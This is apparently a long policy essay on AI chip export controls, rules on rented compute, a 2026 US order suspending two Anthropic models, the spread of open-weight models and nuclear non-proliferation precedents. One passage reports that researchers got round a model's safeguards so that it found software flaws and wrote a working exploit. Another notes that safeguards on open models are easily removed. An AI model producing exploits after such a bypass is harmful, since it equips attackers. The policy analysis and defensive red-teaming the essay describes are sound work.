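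Chinese chips have since taken over some of the work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes them running popular models and starting to train new ones. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training models on these chips is harder than running them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

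Nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls. The lag of several months is weak evidence of their effect on its own, since companies with unrestricted access to chips also trail the leaders. The trend in the lag is not much more informative. American officials expected the controls to have a greater effect once Nvidia's Blackwell chips became standard outside China, which Rhodium predicted in a 2025 analysis would happen by 2026. The general lag showed no clear trend through that year. The controls may have offset gains that China would otherwise have made, or distillation and published research may have allowed Chinese developers to keep up with fewer chips. The evidence supports a confident conclusion about the controls' effect on computing capacity, but only a tentative one about their effect on model quality.

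### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics warned in 2022 that the controls would help China's chip designers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* sets out their reasoning. Chinese designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and could not improve because they had too few customers. Removing Nvidia from the market would send its revenue to these designers, allowing them to improve. Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, argued that it was better to keep China dependent on American technology.

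Some evidence supports the claim that export controls speed up China's self-reliance in chips. Huawei will nearly double its output of AI chips in 2026 and has customers waiting. In early 2025, anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its AI production line from 20 to 40 percent in a year. According to Rhodium's analysis from that time, American policymakers had stopped disputing the claim and accepted faster self-reliance as a drawback of the controls.

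One reply is that China had already chosen self-reliance. Toner says that by 2015 at the latest, China was expecting an American cut-off, and she thinks Washington's action against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE confirmed that expectation years before the 2022 rule. By the time of her interview, Beijing was blocking purchases of some Nvidia chips. She thought this might be a bargaining move, but China will not become dependent on American chips if it refuses to buy them.

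A stronger reply is that production has physical limits, because extra revenue cannot quickly replace machines that only foreign companies make. Toner says that any control should be judged by what the buyer will do instead. A country denied one supplier's light bulbs will buy another's, but a single Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines. She therefore finds the case for controlling chipmaking equipment more solid than the case for controlling chips, and regrets that the argument over chips has distracted officials from equipment. Controls on equipment also keep China dependent on American chips, as Huang said he wanted.

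Controls on chipmaking equipment also have gaps. The Netherlands and Japan restricted spare parts for advanced machines but still let their companies service the machines already in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would take over the work and learn from it.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. They would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate, based on Epoch AI's figures, since an H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100. Selling China chips to slow the growth of its domestic industry would therefore immediately provide capacity that the industry might take years to supply. CFR also says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's. This seems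 inconsistent with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

Rhodium's scenarios allow a rough test of the self-reliance argument. In the worst case for the controls, strict enforcement makes Chinese chip production grow quickly, while a transactional approach would have kept it slow. The gap in computing power in 2030 is then 5-fold under either policy, so strict enforcement has gained nothing by that date, and China has a stronger chip industry for the decade that follows. But China would still have had much less computing power in 2027, when the gap is 12-fold under strict enforcement and 7-fold under the transactional approach. If the controls speed up Chinese production by any less than this, strict enforcement also leaves a wider gap in 2030.

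How much those early years matter depends on how AI develops. Rhodium says the dispute in Washington is about recursive self-improvement. If recursive self-improvement gives the first country to achieve it a decisive lead within months, a temporary advantage in computing capacity could settle the contest between countries, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s would come too late to change that. If its effects are gradual, that industry could be the more important result of the controls.

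## Rules on rented computing power and hosted models

Until November 2026, American chip controls mostly governed where sellers could ship advanced chips, not who could use them remotely. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. According to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, trains on rented computers and prefers providers outside China.

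A company that rents chips can use them much as if it owned them, to train a new model or to serve its customers. It gains computing capacity but must still supply its own data and build or download its own model. A person who uses a hosted model gets only the model's answers. Those answers may be months ahead of anything the person could produce alone, but access lasts only as long as the developer allows.

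Chip controls covered neither kind of access because of how BIS defined an export. In 2009 it advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS also did not treat foreign use of software on an American server as an export, as long as the users could not download the software or obtain its code.

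In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Without waiting for the bill, the Commerce Department acted under existing law on hosted models in June and on rented chips in November.

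### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The rule that took effect on 19 November affects the rental business by controlling the chips it needs. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

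According to Morrison Foerster, computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), either at one data centre or across several that share resources and balance work as a single system. The rule also covers later changes of use. If an operator bought its chips to serve Malaysian customers and then uses them to offer a Chinese company computing power above that threshold, it needs a licence at that point.

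Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to operators that want to keep buying new chips, but less so to those that already have all they need.

A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if monthly reports go to the government. Recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies are also exempt. This second exemption could be hard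 to police, because the same chips can train a language model and somebody has to check which job the customer is running.

### What 12 million units amount to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number*

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. At that rating, 12 million TPP is about 760 chips. Figures for the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule support the rating. The rule's exemption for small orders was 26.9 million TPP a year, according to an earlier Wiley alert, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The White House described the same exemption as about 1,700 chips, which also works out to about 15,800 TPP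 each.

The table compares the threshold with that exemption and with two data centres, using Epoch AI's estimates. The last column assumes that every chip runs at 40 percent of its peak speed.

| | H100s or equivalent | Multiple of the threshold | Time to complete 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 760 | 1 | 10 years |
| Small-order exemption of January 2025 | 1,700 | 2 | 4.7 years |
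| Huawei's site at Horinger | 81,000 | about 110 | 5 weeks |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million | about 1,500 | 2 to 3 days |

Nobody could train a frontier model in a reasonable time on 760 H100s. If the government had wanted to stop only frontier training runs, it could have set the threshold many times higher. Yet the rule's text gives training as its purpose. It says the restrictions will hinder companies from countries of concern in using American chips "to train advanced SI models", as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes it. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the rule's term for AI.)

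One justification for such a low threshold is that small rentals add up. A Chinese developer could rent 750 chips from each of 20 unconnected providers and have 15,000 in total. These would be of little use for one large training run, which needs chips that constantly exchange data, but they would work well for serving customers or running many small experiments. The rule therefore obstructs training more than deployment, at least for a developer willing to deal with many providers. A higher threshold would have allowed far more of both training and deployment.

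Like the small-order exemption, the threshold leaves a small group of attackers all the chips it needs, enough for 11 installations of Kimi K3, and the group need not be Chinese or rent abroad. The threshold also doesn't hold Chinese companies below a fixed level of ability. At Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, a six-month training run on 760 H100s that starts 16 months from now could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The rule is best understood as a limit on how much computing capacity one state's companies have relative to others.

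### Early reports and forecasts

Evidence from the first weeks is thin and comes mostly from anonymous sources. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot's rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source thought the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, though the rule cannot have caused the original delay because it took effect only that month.

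There are also signs that data centres in Asia expect to lose Chinese customers. The Business Times reported that some were approaching American clients as replacements, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7 percent since the end of October. Either lower Chinese demand or new supply could explain the lower price.

Moonshot's forecast is about the time between its releases, not its lag behind the leaders. Suppose each Moonshot model, on release, matches an American model that is five months old. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. With a release every six months, the lag ranges from five to 11 months and averages eight. With a release every 12 months, it ranges from five to 17 months and averages 11. Doubling the interval would therefore add three months to the average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as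 before. The effect on the best Chinese model available at any time would be smaller, because other companies release models in between.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, forecasts that Chinese models as a whole may fall up to nine months behind. Most estimates for 2026 already put the lag at four to eight months, so this would be a modest change. It could take a year or more to detect, because measured lags vary so much from model to model. Both forecasts also depend on how many licences BIS grants.

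If the delays do happen, they will also affect people the rule doesn't cover, because Moonshot and Z.AI publish the weights of their leading models. Delaying a new version of Kimi or GLM would delay access for every criminal group, hospital and university that would have downloaded it. A control designed to hold back a rival state would then lengthen the diffusion lag for small actors worldwide, although it could never reach them directly.

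### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States.

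Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested the same tasks on other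 models, several weaker ones found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models to a small group of partners first. Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

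The order stopped people from using the models, but Anthropic kept the weights and could still train new models. The order may have slowed research a little, because foreign staff lost access for two weeks. Rozenshtein points out that these staff could have included the people needed to repair the safeguards. Such an order would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control, because a dangerous system could keep running inside the company that built it.

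Its value against misuse depends on what substitutes attackers have. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have gotten the abilities in the Amazon report from another model the same evening, so the order withheld nothing from that attacker. Some defenders lost more, because they had no equally permissive replacement for Mythos 5 with reduced safeguards. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, concluded that the order had hurt cyber defenders. The case for the order would have been much stronger if the bypass had unlocked abilities that only Mythos 5 had.

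The episode did show how quickly a government can act on a hosted model. Within hours of the letter, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that this distinguishes hosted AI from earlier strategic exports. A fighter aircraft is largely fixed once the buyer has it, but the seller of a hosted model can still change what it does, monitor how customers use it, or withdraw it.

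### Whether access is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public notice. It had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the tool isn't new, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

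The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians and Britons.

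The deeper difficulty is that export law deals with the transfer of things, and a person who puts a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible and distinguishes three things it might control:

- **The weights.** They fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
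- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information that is necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters could not block such answers.
- **Any use of the model.** This is how Anthropic understood the order, and it is the hardest reading to defend, because BIS has long held that using software remotely is not an export.

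*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical that access to a hosted model is an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it is a "release", and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The user of a hosted model sees neither its weights nor its code.

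According to the essay, Commerce will probably cite distillation and argue that access gives away part of a model if a foreign laboratory can copy the model by questioning it. But under the regulations, showing a program's compiled version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with a model an export.

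On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later without conceding that it had exceeded its authority. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute in the government's favour. The government has clearer legal authority for the November rule, since it requires a licence for moving or reassigning chips, which are physical goods that BIS has always controlled.

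### Limits on distillation

Distillation is a weak legal argument for the June order but a much stronger reason for policy. A laboratory must send a model an enormous number of questions and train on the replies to copy it, while a person planning one attack may need only a few answers. Developers can therefore look for distillation in the volume and pattern of requests, and they have less need to know users' nationalities. A rule based on nationality shuts out millions of harmless users, and a determined laboratory can get around it with accounts in other names.

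So far the developers have done most of this work themselves. Their efforts may already have had an effect. In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, one source attributed the delay of GLM-5.5 partly to improved American safeguards against distillation. That is a single anonymous account, and Z.AI still released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

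Restrictions on distillation and on rented chips reinforce each other, because distillation saves computing power. In the earlier formula for waiting times, doubling a follower's training costs adds about three months at the central estimate. Nobody has measured how much either restriction would raise those costs, but if losing access to a leader's outputs doubled them and losing rented chips doubled them again, the delay would be about six months.

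Strict limits on distillation would lengthen the follower's lag while the leader keeps moving, but they would also make a pause by American companies alone less effective. A follower that relies on distilling the leader's models has to slow down when the leader pauses, because there is nothing new to copy. If distillation becomes impossible, the follower has to develop its own methods, and a pause by the leader will then hold it back less.

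### Whether restrictions push users towards Chinese models

The most common objection to the June order was that it would send customers to China. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, calls this a familiar pattern. When American controls are too strict, buyers turn to other suppliers, since an inferior product is still better than none, and other countries develop their own versions. He says this happened with night-vision equipment and communications satellites.

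Some American companies were using Chinese models by that summer. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that the start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify were running Chinese open-weight models. The reason in each case was cost. The examples show that switching is easy, but they are little help in estimating how many customers left because of the 18-day order.

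Chicago Policy Review accepts that broad or unpredictable restrictions could drive allies away, but argues that Europe would gain little by turning to China, because it would exchange its dependence on the United States for one that is probably deeper and harder to contest. This argument is persuasive for Chinese hosted services but less so for open-weight models, since a company that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Beijing decides and depends on China only for the next version.

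For catastrophic risk, lost American sales matter less than the lost oversight Gomes warned about, when customers move to models that nobody monitors. This is a reason for narrow restrictions, such as limiting the most dangerous hacking abilities to vetted users, rather than withdrawing a whole model. The objection is also weaker against the November rule, which takes no model away from anyone outside the countries it targets. If the rule delays the next Chinese models, as Moonshot expects, people whom American companies turn away will have a weaker alternative.

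Reinsch doubts that either strict or loose controls work, and concludes that the United States should rely on "running faster". Doing so would keep American models attractive and preserve the lead over China, but it would also make each new danger first appear sooner.

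## What changes when model weights are published

The June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect within hours because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled. No government could do the same to Kimi K3 now that its weights are public, because anyone with enough storage can keep a copy. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service in mid-July and, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), planned to release the full weights by 27 July, which it did.

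### What publication makes permanent

Meta learned in 2023 how hard it is to recall a model. It announced Llama on 24 February and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials, but by 3 March somebody had leaked them. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that Meta at first fought to remove the copies. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download.

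*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has little power to enforce it. The paper cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

Once a model's weights are published, its developer also cannot monitor or fix every copy. Moonshot can watch for abuse on its own service, but it cannot see what people ask a private copy or ban them from using it. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 for every user at once, but if Moonshot published a corrected K3, an attacker would keep the old one.

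Users can also change how a published model behaves, and can often remove its safeguards easily, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Özcan and colleagues cite research in which people who adapted a model for a harmless purpose accidentally weakened its safeguards, and standard tests often missed the change. Default safeguards on an open model therefore mainly restrain people who don't try to get past them.

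Published weights don't improve by themselves, so the danger from one release can shrink as people fix the flaws the model can find. This helps somewhat against hacking, but much less against a biological weapon for which there is no adequate defence.

### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs chips with enough memory to run it. Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in four bits (half a byte) each. At that size, all of them would take about 1.4 terabytes, but some parts need more precision, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured the full download at 1.56 terabytes. The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on.

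vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running models, gives the practical minimum as eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, eight comparable AMD chips, or 16 of Nvidia's older B200s. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory between them, according to a user's post on the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. They fit in one server, and Dell sells a compatible model. Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more chips is for serving many customers efficiently.

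Older chips also work. The day after Moonshot published the weights, Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 H100s, which were not on the list of supported chips. The machines cost $64 an hour to rent, or about $11,000 a week. A criminal group or a hospital could afford that, although the hospital might struggle to find staff to set it up.

Users who can wait may not need specialised chips. K3 contains 896 groups of parameters called experts and uses only 16 for each token, a word or piece of a word. The machine has to store all the experts but reads only about 104 billion parameters per token, or 52 gigabytes at half a byte each. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's proposal, would keep the model in the ordinary memory of a second-hand server with 16 memory channels. At 25.6 gigabytes a second per channel, the usual top speed for that type of memory, the server could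 read about 410 gigabytes a second and generate at most eight tokens a second. A million tokens would take about 35 hours. vLLM reached 370 tokens a second for a single user on 16 recent Nvidia chips, which would finish the same job in 45 minutes.

Smaller derived models lower the hardware requirement much further. Notebookcheck reported in 2025 that distilled versions of DeepSeek's models ran on home graphics cards with 12 gigabytes of memory. Distilled models lose some of the large model's ability, which is partly why the models that run on gaming cards trail the frontier. Publishing the large model's weights makes distilled models easier to produce, because they are trained on its answers and nobody can limit how many answers a private copy generates.

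### Why capacity still matters when weights are free

Owning a model does not provide the computers to run it. When Moonshot launched K3, demand was so high that the company had to pause new subscriptions for lack of computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

The next table shows how many installations of 32 H100s, the size of Hyperstack's, each actor could run. The data-centre figures are Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents, so the results are rough.

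| Hardware | H100s or equivalent | Installations of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| One rented cluster | 32 | 1 |
| Threshold in the American rule of November 2026 | 760 | 23 |
| Huawei's site at Horinger | 81,000 | about 2,500 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million | about 37,500 |

Every actor in the table has the same model weights, but the largest could do tens of thousands of times as much work with them as the smallest. This advantage matters mainly between states.

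A single installation still gives a small group a lot of capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured 6,083 tokens a second per chip, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. At that rate, an eight-chip server could run about 970 sessions at once, or fewer if the measured rate includes tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. That is enough for most attacks that depend on a few hundred attempts.

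### Who uses open models and who hosts them

Open models' share of all AI use is hard to measure because nobody can count what people do with private copies. Meta reported nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models by 2024, but downloads are a poor measure of use, since one download can serve a million customers and another may never be run. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. Some of the ten were about 400 times larger than others, so a high download count may reflect the spread of small models more than the spread of frontier ability.

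Lower prices give people a strong reason to switch to open models. Björkegren cites two papers that found that open models were 70 to 90 percent cheaper than closed models of equal ability. In one online marketplace, open models' share changed with their relative price and performance.

Governments are also building on published weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their approach, 23 built on existing open-weight models, including four that also built models from scratch. The other 17 started from scratch.

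Most people who use a model as large as K3 will reach it through a hosting company. Google Cloud supported K3 from the day of its release, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026) lists 20 August as the date NVIDIA's own service added it. Hosts did not need Moonshot's help. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the small provider Umans AI describes serving the model from the first day without a partnership. Anyone who could pay a host could therefore use K3 within about a day of its publication.

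These hosts can refuse customers and watch for abuse much as a developer can. Publication ends Moonshot's monitoring, but users escape all monitoring only if they run the model themselves or find a host that doesn't watch for abuse.

### Where export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. There seem to be four points between training and use where a government could try to intervene, through export law or other means.

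| Point of control | What it could change | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and rented computers used for training | Date and quality of the next open model | Every model already published |
| Access to leading hosted models | How much the next open model gains from distillation | Progress that followers make by themselves |
| Chips used to run models | Number of copies that a state or large company can run | A group with a few dozen older chips |
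| Companies that host open models | Access for people without their own hardware | Private copies and foreign hosts |

The November 2026 rule on rented chips works mainly at the first point, so it can delay small actors only by slowing the publishers they depend on.

For models that are already public, the companies that host them are the most promising place to apply controls. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary that opposes export controls on AI, argues that policymakers should focus on the companies that provide access. Export law is poorly suited to remote access, so an ordinary safety rule for hosts, such as a duty to check customers who ask for hacking work, would fit better. Such a rule would stop some casual attackers but not a group that can rent bare machines for $64 an hour and install the model itself.

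### The arguments over restricting publication

Supporters of limits on publishing weights start from the fact that publication cannot be undone. They argue that a government safety review achieves nothing unless someone can keep a model that fails it off the market. Tech Policy Press published a version of this argument that would apply the American government's risk reviews to open models and ban those that fail. It answers the objection that users can remove an open model's safeguards by pointing out that people can defeat a closed model's safeguards too. That comparison is weak, because only the developer of a closed model can respond to an attack. But this difference strengthens the case for reviewing open models before publication, while they can still be withheld.

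Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. They note that no common standard exists for this, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The case against limits rests partly on competition. NVIDIA's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, says that open models lower costs and let customers keep control of their own data instead of depending on one supplier. It also accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released. NVIDIA has a commercial interest, since customers who run their own models need chips, but the price data support the claim about costs. Open weights also let outside researchers examine and modify a model without its developer's permission, and they give defenders a tool that no company can withdraw during an attack.

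Countries without a leading AI company have a further reason to want open weights. In *Open or closed AI?*, written in Singapore, Jaipragas (2026) took the events of that summer as a warning that both Washington and Beijing would be willing to cut other countries off from frontier models. A country would keep any weights already on its own servers, but it could still be denied the next version. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another by adopting Chinese open models uncritically. Lawfare compares these models to the Chinese equipment in Ethiopia's telephone network. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to become less dependent on that equipment. The comparison goes a little too far, because a country can keep using an old model free of charge while it looks for a replacement.

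Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, published by CSIS, writes that the United States bet on leading through frontier models and that this bet may be losing ground to a cheaper open alternative. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority. Good ones could attract ordinary users and spare them some accidents, but they would do little about deliberate misuse, since an attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

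Even if a ban were desirable, it might not work. The strongest open models in September 2026 included GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese. Tech Policy Press quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. That is nearly right, but a ban could also stop American hosts from serving the models, which would inconvenience attackers who have no hardware of their own. It would hinder defenders more, because they obey the law. American courts might also object to a ban. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

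### Where Chinese policy stands

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights at any time. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, and disagrees with observers who took the remark as a commitment to open weights. The phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

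Publishing model weights has benefited China so far. It has put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped start-ups attract money and staff, and undercut expensive American services. It also suits companies that are short of chips, since much of the computing needed to serve users runs on other people's computers.

Beijing seems more likely to close its models because of a cyber threat to China itself than because they help dissidents, though people often predict the latter. Webster thinks help to dissidents is unlikely to be the trigger, because the state already watches online communication closely and the best models need expensive hardware. In August, Webster could cite the British and American finding that K3 was well behind the leading models at hacking. That finding was reassuring only until the autumn, when the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

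In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models, but the releases continued. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from K3.1 Pro may be the kind of compromise Beijing prefers, though it is not known whether officials asked for it.

### Restraint by one country and by several

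The day after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Lawfare called the release the market's reply, although Z.ai must have finished the model before the order. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Restraint by one publisher achieves little in such a market because users need only one source:

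*open-weight lag = the shortest lag among developers willing to publish*

In an invented example, two Chinese developers can match a new frontier model after five and six months, an American developer after ten, and a poorer developer elsewhere after 20. All four would normally publish their weights.

| Who stops publishing | Open-weight lag | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 months | none |
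| The American developer | 5 months | none |
| The faster Chinese developer | 6 months | 1 month |
| Both Chinese developers | 10 months | 5 months |
| Both Chinese developers and the American one | 20 months | 15 months |

The value of an American ban depends on who else takes part. Here it adds no time by itself, but it adds ten months once China has also stopped.

The example probably understates what the leading publishers contribute, because weaker developers build on their work. Without Qwen, Rio would have needed another base model or a much larger budget. On the other hand, the example ignores theft and the temptation to keep publishing after everyone else has stopped, since the one remaining publisher would get all the attention and customers.

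An agreement would need few members at first. The four leading models Hedlin lists come from four companies under one government, which has the power to stop them. The United States would have to bind its own developers in return. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, Hedlin observed that open-weight models were receiving surprisingly little attention.

Such an agreement would delay the spread of a capability but could not prevent it permanently. If the next developers willing to publish had a tenth of the members' budgets, the earlier cost formula implies that they would need about ten months longer to train an equivalent model, with a range from six months to about two years. After that, either new members would have to join, or the agreement would have to stop covering models at that level of capability and apply only to newer ones.

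A limit on publishing weights would be easier to verify than a limit on training, since publication is visible to everyone. But the first violation would release the model permanently, so members of an agreement would need to inspect models before release or agree on a fixed delay during which defenders could use them first.

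## Nuclear and missile controls: slowing spread after the first weapon

An agreement among a few governments to withhold model weights would resemble the rules that exporters of nuclear and missile technology have followed for decades. Governments adopted those rules after the weapons already existed. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in 1945, and an early plan to put the technology under international control failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them, took effect only in 1970. Trager (2022) writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that broad peacetime efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading began in 1945, and that earlier agreements had mostly limited what armies could use in war. Nuclear history is good evidence on how much governments can slow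 a technology's spread, but it offers little evidence on delaying its first development.

### Forecasts and the number of nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Later in the same news conference he raised the upper figure to 25, as Gard (2012) recounts in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*. According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), the Defense Department had made a less gloomy forecast that year. It predicted eight more nuclear states and thought that cost, lack of military need and foreign reactions might deter others. There were about seven nuclear states in 1975, and SIPRI (2026) counts nine today, not including South Africa, which built weapons and then gave them up.

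Forecasts about terrorists were also wrong. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1982 that an organisation other than a government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s or, failing that, in the 1990s. No such group has done so. The political scientist Jacques Hymans quotes this prediction in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* as one of many that treated the bomb as increasingly easy to build.

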